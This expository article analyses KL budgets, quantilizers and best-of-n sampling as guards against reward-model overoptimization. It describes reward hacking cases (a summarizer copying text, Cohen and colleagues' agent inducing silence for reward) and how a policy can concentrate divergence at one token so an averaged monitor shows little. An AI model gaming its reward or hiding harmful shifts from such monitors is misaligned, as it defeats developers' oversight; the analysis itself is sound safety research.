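# KL budgets as a safety guarantee, and their failure when proxy rewards have heavy-tailed errors

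## The base policy, the proxy reward and the distance between policies

A KL budget is a limit on how far training may move an AI system's behaviour from that of an earlier system that its developers trust. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler defined in 1951. Developers of language models limit this divergence because the score they train on only approximates what they want, and a system optimized hard enough for a flawed score may produce outputs that score very well but are useless or harmful. They hope that staying near the trusted system prevents this. Whether it does depends largely on how often the score is very wrong, and probability theory can treat that question exactly.

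### A score in place of the goal

A policy assigns a probability to every possible output. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible reply, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. Optimization starts from the base policy, π₀, which is usually a model already trained on a large body of text and perhaps on examples of good answers. The result of optimization is the policy π. Calling π₀ trusted means little more than that it seldom produces anything terrible.

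Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 write four continuations of a passage and asked people to pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks by scoring each text. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and reward, then shifted GPT-2 toward texts with high scores. After 5,000 picks, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time when the aim was positive sentiment, and 86 percent when it was vivid description. The general method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

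The same experiments include an example of a flawed score. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize, using 60,000 labeler choices, and the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries, by 96 percent to 4 on the posts and 84 to 16 on the articles. The researchers suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do. The reward model had learned to predict the labelers' choices, which did not quite match what the researchers meant by a good summary.

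Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy reward that training optimizes, V is the true utility of an output, meaning what the designers want from it, and X is the error. *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the same letters. The equation assumes nothing, since X is defined as U − V. The assumptions that matter are about how large X can get, how often it gets that large, and whether it is related to V. Nobody observes V during training, so nobody observes X either.

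Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a remark about monetary policy in 1975 similar to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The decomposition shows the mildest form of the problem, since selecting outputs for high U partly selects them for high X. If V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, an output with a score of 6 has an average true utility of only 3. This is harmless, because higher U still means higher V on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "overoptimization" for the more serious case where optimizing the proxy further starts to hurt the true objective. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing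 the measure does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does damage. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which law applies. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for policies with enormous proxy reward but no more true utility than the base policy.

A policy trained only to maximize the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. RLHF therefore typically penalizes the policy π for moving away from a reference model π₀. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the penalty stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a pre-specified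 divergence budget as the consensus recipe against over-optimization. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the usual measure of distance is an average and puts no direct limit on any single output.

### KL divergence

For a single prompt, the divergence of π from π₀ is

D = KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability ratio, the number of times more often π gives y than π₀ does. D is therefore the average log ratio over the outputs that π itself produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

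For example, a base policy might produce an ordinary output with probability 0.99 and an odd one with probability 0.01, and training might raise the odd one's probability to 0.10. The ratio of new to old probability is then 10 for the odd output and 0.90/0.99, or 0.909, for the ordinary one. This tenfold increase in the odd output's probability gives D = 0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln 0.909 = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats. If π gave the odd output every time, D would be ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

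More generally, suppose π draws from π₀ but discards every output outside a set that has probability p under π₀. Each remaining output is 1/p times as likely under π as under π₀, so D = ln(1/p). Ziegler and colleagues ran their style experiments at 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Ten nats is enough for every output of a policy to be of a kind that the base policy produces only about once in 22,000 draws.

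KL divergence is not symmetric, and every guarantee in this subject depends on which policy comes first. Swapping the two in the example gives 0.071 nats instead of 0.144. A policy that drops the odd output altogether has KL(π‖π₀) of only 0.01 nats, while KL(π₀‖π) is infinite. A policy that adds some third output which π₀ never gives has infinite KL(π‖π₀) and a finite divergence the other way. So KL(π‖π₀), which machine-learning papers call the reverse KL, puts little penalty on giving up old behaviour but does penalize new behaviour. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes the reverse direction as penalizing high probability where the reference has low, and the forward direction as penalizing low probability where the reference has high. For a safety limit, the reverse direction is clearly the right choice of the two, but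 its penalty grows slowly, with only the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀.

The choice is also practical, because KL(π‖π₀) is an average over π's own outputs, which reinforcement learning generates anyway. Estimating it requires only the difference ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) for each sampled reply y, which is the sum of the differences for its tokens (words and word fragments). With many prompts, D is also averaged over prompts, as in Aouad and colleagues' formulation, so a policy can have a small D and still be far from π₀ on a few of them.

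### A cap or a price

A KL budget is a cap: maximize the expected proxy reward E[U] over all policies with KL(π‖π₀) no greater than a fixed D. A KL penalty is a price: maximize

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where β is the amount of reward that one nat of divergence costs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same image, with β pricing movement away from the reference distribution. Under a large β the policy barely moves; under a small one it chases reward.

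The penalized problem has an explicit solution when a certain average is finite. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_π₀[ e^(U/β) ].

This is exponential tilting: multiply each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward, then divide by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. To see that π\* is the best possible policy, solve its definition for U, which gives U = β ln Z + β ln(π\*/π₀), and substitute:

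E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z + β E_π[ ln(π\*/π₀) − ln(π/π₀) ]

= β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not involve π, and the second is never positive and is zero only at π = π\*. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) state this identity for finite Z in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. In the two-output example, suppose the odd output scores 5β higher than the ordinary one. Tilting multiplies its relative weight by e⁵, about 148, which raises its probability from 1 percent to 60 percent and puts the tilted policy 2.1 nats from the base policy. The formula depends on the reward only through U, so the result is the same whether the extra 5β comes from V or from X.

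The formula also implies that an output with zero probability under π₀ keeps zero probability however well it scores, though this offers little protection for language models, since almost every string has some tiny positive probability. As β shrinks toward zero, π\* concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that π₀ can produce. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that with no KL term the optimal policy is to produce the top-scoring text repeatedly, even if the reward is perfect. They interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian update, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence. Their argument matters when judging the record of KL penalties in practice, because a penalty can be useful for keeping text varied and fluent without necessarily doing anything about errors in the reward.

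When the tilted optimum π\* exists, capping the divergence and penalizing it give the same family of policies, because lowering β raises the divergence of π\* and one can usually choose β to match a given D. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training. They raised β by at most 2 percent per step when the measured divergence was above its target, and lowered it when the divergence was below. A penalty adjusted this way behaves much like a budget, but a penalty with fixed β does not, because a policy that finds enough reward can outweigh the penalty at any distance.

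### Heavy and light tails

Whether Z is finite depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare under π₀. Draw outputs from the base policy and X becomes a random number with a distribution of its own. The right-hand tail of that distribution is the chance that X exceeds some large x. Three examples show how differently tails can behave:

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 | Average value, given that it exceeds 10 |
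|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 10.1 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 11 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x ≥ 1) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 15 |

The power law has the smallest standard deviation of the three, 0.87 against 1 for the other two, so a heavy tail does not require a wide spread. It differs from the others in that doubling a threshold reduces the probability of exceeding it by only a factor of 8. Under the power law, an error above 10 is likely to be well above 10, whereas under the normal distribution it is almost certain to be barely above.

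A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential. In Kwa and colleagues' formal definition, e^(tx) times the chance of exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. A distribution is light-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. The power law and the lognormal are heavy-tailed; the normal and the exponential are light-tailed. The proxy reward's tail under π₀ determines the values of β for which Z is finite. If the reward is standard normal, Z is finite at every β. If it is exponential with mean 1, Z is finite only when β is greater than 1. If it follows the power law, Z is infinite at every β, and the formula for π\* does not define a policy.

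A reward model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

### From one policy to the other

Designers know something about π₀, perhaps that it rarely gives dangerous instructions or that its average cost is small, and they would like to conclude something about π. Every guarantee about KL budgets and their relatives makes this step, which probabilists call a change of measure. Its basic form is an identity. For any quantity f that depends on the output, and any π that gives only outputs π₀ can also give,

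E_π[f] = E_π₀[ (π/π₀) f ].

The average of f under the new policy equals its average under the base policy when each output is weighted by its probability ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Limiting these ratios therefore limits the new average. Quantilizers, which sample from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs, cap every ratio at 1/q. A KL budget is a weaker constraint because it limits only the average logarithm of the ratio.

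What that grip does allow follows from the identity for tilting. Set β = 1, put f in place of U, and drop the term −KL(π‖π\*), which can only lower the total. The result is

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[ e^f ].

Aouad and colleagues use this inequality to bound how much true reward any policy can gain within a budget. Everything on the right except the divergence is a property of the base policy. If f is heavy-tailed under π₀, the last term is infinite, so the inequality holds but gives no finite bound. Multiplying f by a small positive constant leaves the term infinite.

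If π₀ does something dreadful once in a million outputs, the maximum frequency with which π can do it at distance D depends only on that base probability and D, whatever the reward was. But to tell whether a policy that has gained proxy reward within its KL limit has gained any true utility, we need to know about X.

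## How a cap on probability ratios limits every expected cost

Capping how many times likelier any single output may become gives a kind of guarantee that requires no knowledge of X. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced an optimizer of this kind in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. Her paper appeared the next year in *AI, Ethics, and Society*, a workshop collection from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

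A quantilizer ranks all outputs by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from them in proportion to π₀. Each output in that top fraction has probability π₀(y)/q, and every other output has probability zero. If an output straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability, which is less than π₀(y)/q. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the base policy, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer of proxy reward over the outputs that π₀ can produce.

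The base policy might be a model of what people do. MIRI gives the example of an AI system whose task is to cure cancer. Giving people another fatal illness would also lower the cancer rate, and that plan might score very highly under a badly specified goal. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer with a moderate q will almost never do it either.

### The cost bound

Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the amount by which an output leaves things worse than no output would have. Nobody needs to know what c is. The proof takes three lines:

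π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every output y

π(y) c(y) ≤ π₀(y) c(y)/q, because c(y) is not negative

E_π[c] ≤ E_π₀[c]/q, by adding up over all outputs.

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent therefore has at most 10 times the base policy's expected cost, and one that draws from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. The proof does not use the proxy reward, so the bound holds even if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed or an adversary designed the reward model.

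Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million outputs and q = 0.01. If c is 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else, the bound limits the quantilizer's probability of disaster to 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 10⁻⁴. The quantilizer reaches this limit only if every disastrous output ranks in the top 1 percent. Its divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, by the formula in the previous section. But a KL budget of 4.6 nats would also allow policies whose probability of disaster is thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁴.

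The converse also holds. Suppose a policy π has at most K times the base policy π₀'s expected cost for every non-negative cost function c. For any output y, let c be 1 for y and 0 for all other outputs. The expected cost under each policy is then its probability of producing y, so π(y) ≤ K π₀(y). Since this holds for every y, a multiplicative bound on all unknown costs is equivalent to a cap on all probability ratios. Designers who want such a bound on harms they cannot specify therefore cannot use a looser constraint.

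### Why the top fraction is the best choice

The cap limits the probability of each output y to π₀(y)/q. These limits add up to 1/q, but a policy's probabilities add up to only 1, so some outputs must stay below their limits. If a policy gives probability to a low-scoring output while a higher-scoring one is below its limit, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher raises the average score without breaking the cap. The quantilizer is the only policy that can't be improved this way, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs their maximum probability and the rest none.

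A similar argument covers true utility V in the worst case. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output, so that its error X is never negative, and X averages at most k under the base policy. An adversary who could choose X would put all of it where π has its largest probability ratio to the base policy. If that ratio is 1/q, X can average as much as k/q under π, so the average of V is guaranteed to be at least E_π[U] − k/q. For a given q, the quantilizer maximizes this bound.

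A smaller q raises both the first term and the damage. If the proxy reward is exponential with mean 1 under π₀, the top fraction q of outputs has an average score of 1 + ln(1/q). With k = 0.01, the guaranteed true utility is 0.99 for the base policy, 4.6 at q = 0.01, and −2.1 at q = 0.001. In this example, the guarantee is highest when q equals k. Designers who know only that the hidden cost averages less than 0.5 should therefore set q to 0.5, which raises their guarantee only from 0.5 to 0.69.

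### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a very common method, has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* therefore undersells the quantilizer by calling it more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-n draws n outputs from the base policy π₀ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, which has probability at most n π₀(y). So every probability ratio is at most n, and the expected value of every non-negative cost is at most n times its value under the base policy. For example, best-of-100 has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

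*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities when no two outputs have equal rewards. Let F(y) be the probability that an output from the base policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = π₀(y), this factors into π₀(y) times a sum of n terms, none larger than 1, so the probability ratio is again at most n. The ratio comes close to n only for outputs near the very top of the reward ranking.

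For the same cap, then, best-of-n is less aggressive than a quantilizer. With exponential rewards of mean 1, best-of-100 has an average score of 5.2, against 5.6 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. It also stays closer to the base policy in KL divergence. To see how close, treat the rewards as continuous and let u be the fraction of base outputs that score below y. The probability ratio at u is n uⁿ⁻¹, and ln u averages −1/n over the outputs that best-of-n returns, so

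D = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 3.6 nats, one less than for the quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as always exact. Their simplest counterexample is a base policy with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is negligible when every output is rare. If no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.00002 nats for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

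Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the upper bound to infinite sets of outputs and to rewards that give several outputs the same score. Mroueh also showed that the formula is exact when the reward identifies each output uniquely and has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Whether the formula is exact or only an upper bound hardly matters for safety, because the cost bound depends on n and not on D.

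### When the base policy has hidden costs

A bound of a hundred times the base policy's expected cost may be acceptable if that cost is small, but it is no guarantee if designers don't know the cost. They may not be able to estimate it by sampling. If one output in a billion does 10¹⁵ units of harm, it adds a million units to the base policy's average cost, and a test of a hundred thousand outputs will almost certainly miss it.

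In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers the obvious candidate for a base policy, a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. The model might instead write as someone who only believes himself to be good. Under stronger selection for impressive plans, it might write as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from. This is the fairer comparison, but designers still need a base model they can trust.

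*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that reduces the dependence on any one model. It takes several models and either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even though nobody knows which those are, whereas an ordinary mixture would be vulnerable to a single unsafe member. However, the safe models must overlap in what they are likely to produce.

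Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked which policy has the best guaranteed true utility when the designers know only that X averages at most k under the base policy. The answer depends on which way the proxy can be badly wrong:

| What is known about X = U − V | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average of V |
|---|---|---|
| X ≥ −c: the proxy may overrate outputs without limit, but underrates them by at most c | A quantilizer, with a suitable q | E_π[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)c |
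| X ≤ c: the proxy may underrate outputs without limit, but overrates them by at most c | Always the top-scoring output, or else the base policy | max U − c, or E_π₀[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | The base policy | E_π₀[U] − k |

The last row is the worrying one. Suppose half of the base policy's outputs are a million units worse than their scores and the other half are a million units better. The average error is zero, so the base policy looks fine, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the bad half. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. This risk seems small for a system that summarizes articles and large for one that runs a company, where ordinary decisions can do enormous good or harm.

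Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxy rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly, another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, reinforcement learning exploited the proxy and performed poorly on the true objective. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the best-scoring human demonstrations, and these did better than reinforcement learning on every task. But they were clearly better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three that met the conditions of the theorem.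 The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so these results do not contradict the theorem, but they suggest that the approximation can eliminate the benefit.

### Repeated decisions

Caps on probability ratios multiply across independent decisions. If a system quantilizes with q = 1/8 in each of two such decisions, a particular pair of choices can become 64 times as likely as under the base policy. After T decisions the cap is (1/q)ᵀ, which soon becomes too large to put a useful limit on expected cost.

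Taylor gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base policy does each with probability one half, so no policy can more than double the probability of either, and each decision looks harmless. But suppose another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. If some sequence of trades encodes a dangerous AI, the base policy produces that sequence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, while a policy that doubles the probability of the required trade each minute produces it with certainty.

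This matters only for costs that depend on a combination of decisions. If the total cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision, the bound of 1/q applies to each term and so to the total. A chatbot that answers a million unrelated questions is probably close to this case. Treating the costs of an agent that carries out a plan over a million steps as such a sum would ignore the harm its steps can do in combination, which is the harm designers should fear most.

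The remedy is to treat the entire sequence as one output and quantilize once, which keeps the cap at 1/q but allows much less optimization of each step. Best-of-n involves the same choice. Beirami and colleagues discuss a blockwise version, which builds a reply piece by piece and picks the best of n candidates for each piece. They report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n one-tenth as large. However, its cap on the probability ratio can be far higher, which a comparison based only on KL would miss. Picking the best of 4 candidates for each of 20 pieces allows a ratio of up to 4²⁰, about a trillion, for the whole reply, while best-of-40 on complete replies allows up to 40.

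### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is effectively a maximizer with restricted outputs. In a long list of outputs drawn from the base policy, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so a maximizer that can only name a position on the list needs about log₂(1/q) bits to match the quantilizer. For q = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits. Conversely, if the base policy picks strategies at random, any strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ will do about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Researchers had already considered restricting an AI's outputs and mostly judged it unsatisfactory, so these critics conclude that quantilizers add nothing.

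The reply to this objection is that the arithmetic is right but the problem lies in the base policy. Random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q to make coffee. But if people steering the robot by joystick make coffee half the time, a model of their steering is a much better base policy. Quantilizing that model at q = 0.25 does better than the people did, and it amounts to a maximizer with 2 bits of choice among human attempts. The reply seems right, because a maximizer that picks one of 100 draws from the base policy is best-of-100, and the cost bound for best-of-100 holds however cleverly it picks.

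The objection is stronger when it concerns usefulness. Finding an output in the top fraction q by sampling takes about 1/q draws, so each further bit of selection doubles the computation, and 20 bits take about a million draws per answer. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce high-scoring outputs without searching for each one, but its usual KL penalty does not cap the probability ratio.

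## How likely a KL budget lets a rare bad outcome become

Without a cap on the probability ratio, a policy within a KL budget can make some outputs hundreds of thousands of times as likely as they were under the base policy π₀. The budget still limits how likely any set of outputs can become, and that limit depends on the budget D and the set's probability under π₀. Let p be the total probability under π₀ of the outputs the designers consider bad, and let t be their total probability under π.

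### Deriving the bound

Suppose an observer sees only a label for each output, "bad" or "not bad". The two policies then look like two biased coins, with divergence

d(t‖p) = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

By the data-processing inequality, this cannot exceed D. Sorting, labelling or summarizing outputs throws information away, so it can only make two policies harder to tell apart. The proof is short. For a bad output y, π(y) is t times the probability of y among π's bad outputs, and π₀(y) is p times its probability among π₀'s bad outputs. The log ratio of π(y) to π₀(y) is therefore ln(t/p) plus a log ratio within the bad group. The same split works for the other outputs, and averaging over π gives

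D = d(t‖p) + t × (KL within the bad group) + (1 − t) × (KL within the rest).

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so d(t‖p) ≤ D.

When t is above p, d(t‖p) rises with t, so this inequality puts a ceiling on t. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) gives the exact ceiling as the value of t above p at which d(t‖p) equals D. Such a value exists only if D is at most ln(1/p). A larger budget lets the policy produce bad outputs every time.

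No simple formula gives that t, but a little algebra gives an upper bound on it. Expanding the logarithms,

d(t‖p) = t ln(1/p) − h(t) + (1 − t) ln(1/(1 − p)),

where h(t) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t. It is never more than ln 2, and the last term is never negative, so t ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ D. Rearranged, this is

π(bad) ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Feldman and Steinke (2017) proved this inequality in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* while studying how often a researcher who reuses the same data will find a pattern that would be very unlikely in fresh data. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) contains a similar result, reached independently. Feldman and Steinke explain that an event of very low probability keeps a "somewhat low probability", which is a fair summary of what a KL budget does.

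The bound also follows from the inequality behind exponential tilting, E_π[f] ≤ D + ln E_π₀[e^f]. Let f be a constant b on bad outputs and zero elsewhere. Then

t ≤ ( D + ln(1 + (e^b − 1)p) ) / b

for every positive b. Choosing b = ln(1/p) gives the formula above with ln(2 − p) in place of ln 2, a slight improvement. Issa and colleagues show that the best choice of b gives the exact ceiling, so for yes-or-no outcomes the tilting inequality loses nothing.

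### A policy that reaches the ceiling

The two leftover terms in the split are zero when π keeps the base policy's proportions within each group. We can build such a policy from π₀ by multiplying the probability of every bad output by t/p and every other probability by (1 − t)/(1 − p). Its divergence from π₀ is exactly d(t‖p), so nobody can prove a lower ceiling from p and D alone.

This policy isn't contrived, since exponential tilting produces it whenever the reward model scores all bad outputs higher than all others by the same margin. If p is one in a million and the margin is 13.3β, the tilted policy gives a bad output 38 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

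At the same divergence, the cost bound holds a quantilizer to 10⁻⁴, about 3,800 times less. The table makes the same comparison at other distances, always for a bad outcome that the base policy produces once in a million outputs:

| Divergence D, in nats | Quantilizer with the same D | KL budget, exact ceiling | KL budget, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | 0.0016 | 0.051 |
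| 0.1 | 0.0000011 | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Even a KL budget of 0.1 nats, far below the 6 and 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, means a one-in-a-million outcome can happen about once in 84 outputs. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence can raise the outcome's original probability by only about a tenth.

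This happens because KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between new and old probabilities over the outputs π produces. The worst policy at 0.1 nats makes bad outputs about 12,000 times as likely as before. Each bad output has a log ratio of 9.4, but only 1.2 percent of outputs are bad, so they add 0.112 nats to the average. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.012. Squaring the ratio for bad outputs would only double their log ratio. A policy can therefore make rare disasters far more likely while adding little to the KL divergence, as long as they remain a small share of its outputs.

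For the same reason, a safer base policy lowers the ceiling by much less than it lowers p. At 4.6 nats, reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² lowers the ceiling only from 0.38 to 0.18, while the quantilizer's limit would fall by a factor of a million.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) is largely about how KL regularization fails, but its introduction states that KL regularization keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if the base policy makes them unlikely. This is true for some combinations of p and D, but not when p is one in a million and D is several nats.

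### Choosing a budget for a given risk

Designers would more naturally start from the risk they can accept. To keep the probability of a bad outcome at or below δ, they need a budget no larger than d(δ‖p). *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* supplies a convenient lower bound on this quantity, and the 2026 paper's inequality gives a budget that is always small enough:

D = δ ( ln(δ/p) − 1 ).

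With p = 10⁻⁶, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a budget of 0.08 nats. Keeping it below 10⁻⁴ requires 0.00036 nats, nearly 13,000 times less than the 4.6 nats at which the quantilizer achieves the same bound. A rougher rule, δ ln(1/p), has the right form and is easy to remember, but the budgets it gives are too large, at 0.14 nats for the first case and 0.0014 for the second. Under any of these formulas, the budget shrinks almost in proportion to the acceptable risk but depends on p only through its logarithm. If the base policy were a million times safer, with p = 10⁻¹², the budget for a risk of 10⁻⁴ would still be only 0.0017 nats.

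The formula with ln 2 is too loose to be useful when the budget is small. At D = 0, π and π₀ are the same policy, so a one-in-a-million risk is unchanged, but the formula gives a ceiling of 5 percent. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) gives a tighter bound for small budgets. With D in nats, it limits π(bad) to the larger of 2D/ln(2/p) and 2.72√(2p). For p = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 0.014 at 0.1 nats, close to the exact 0.012. At 4.6 nats it is 0.63, and the formula with ln 2 gives a tighter bound.

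A budget of a few ten-thousandths of a nat allows almost no optimization. For instance, if the proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under π₀, tilting raises its average by √(2D), which at 0.00036 nats is less than 0.03 standard deviations. So a developer who wants the quantilizer's protection from a KL budget alone must give up nearly all the benefit of training.

### Long outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, and small divergences at each token add up. The split used to prove the bound is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence: the divergence between two distributions over pairs equals the divergence for the first item plus the average divergence for the second item given the first. Applied token by token, it gives

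D = E_π[ sum over tokens of KL( π's next-token distribution ‖ π₀'s next-token distribution ) ],

where both models continue the text that π has written so far. A thousand tokens at an average of 0.01 nats each make 10 nats.

A limit on the total KL divergence doesn't require the policy to spread it evenly across tokens. Suppose that at one token the model begins either a harmless reply or a harmful one, and that π₀ begins the harmful one once in a million times. A policy could match π₀ exactly at the other 999 tokens and use all 10 nats at this one. It would then begin the harmful reply 76 percent of the time, and a monitor that reported only the average would still show 0.01 nats per token. With an average of 0.0138 nats per token, the policy could begin the harmful reply every time.

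Cohen and colleagues observed something like this in training. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, as judged by a separate model. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the base policy. The agent's network was built so that its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a set budget. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern in which teacher and student both said nothing, since an empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its entire budget trying to establish the pattern but could not do so reliably.

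Cohen and colleagues found that lengthening the conversation while holding the total KL divergence fixed did not make the agent behave more like the base model, even though it lowered the divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers advise developers to think in terms of total divergence, and the chain rule supports this advice.

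Ordinary training also seems to change a model's token choices unevenly. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On solutions to competition mathematics problems, one trained version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had next-token distributions almost identical to the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions, and another at more than 98 percent. The differences were largest, on average, near the start of a reply, though large ones also occurred sporadically throughout. Inserting more of the trained model's tokens into the base model's writing gradually recovered the gains from training, and a small fraction of tokens was enough to recover them fully. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's eliminated the gains. The team measured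 Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2, so these figures do not convert into nats of D. The experiments also concerned useful changes, but a harmful change could presumably depend on a small fraction of tokens in the same way.

Capping the divergence at every token, instead of limiting the average, helps against a single bad decision but not against harm that builds up gradually. With a cap of 0.01 nats, the policy could take the harmful turn in the example at most 0.16 percent of the time. But harm could instead depend on 1,000 choices, each a fair coin toss under π₀, with a disaster if 576 or more come up heads. Under π₀ that happens a little less than once in a million runs. A policy that picks heads 57 percent of the time stays just under the cap on every choice, yet causes the disaster in about 36 percent of runs.

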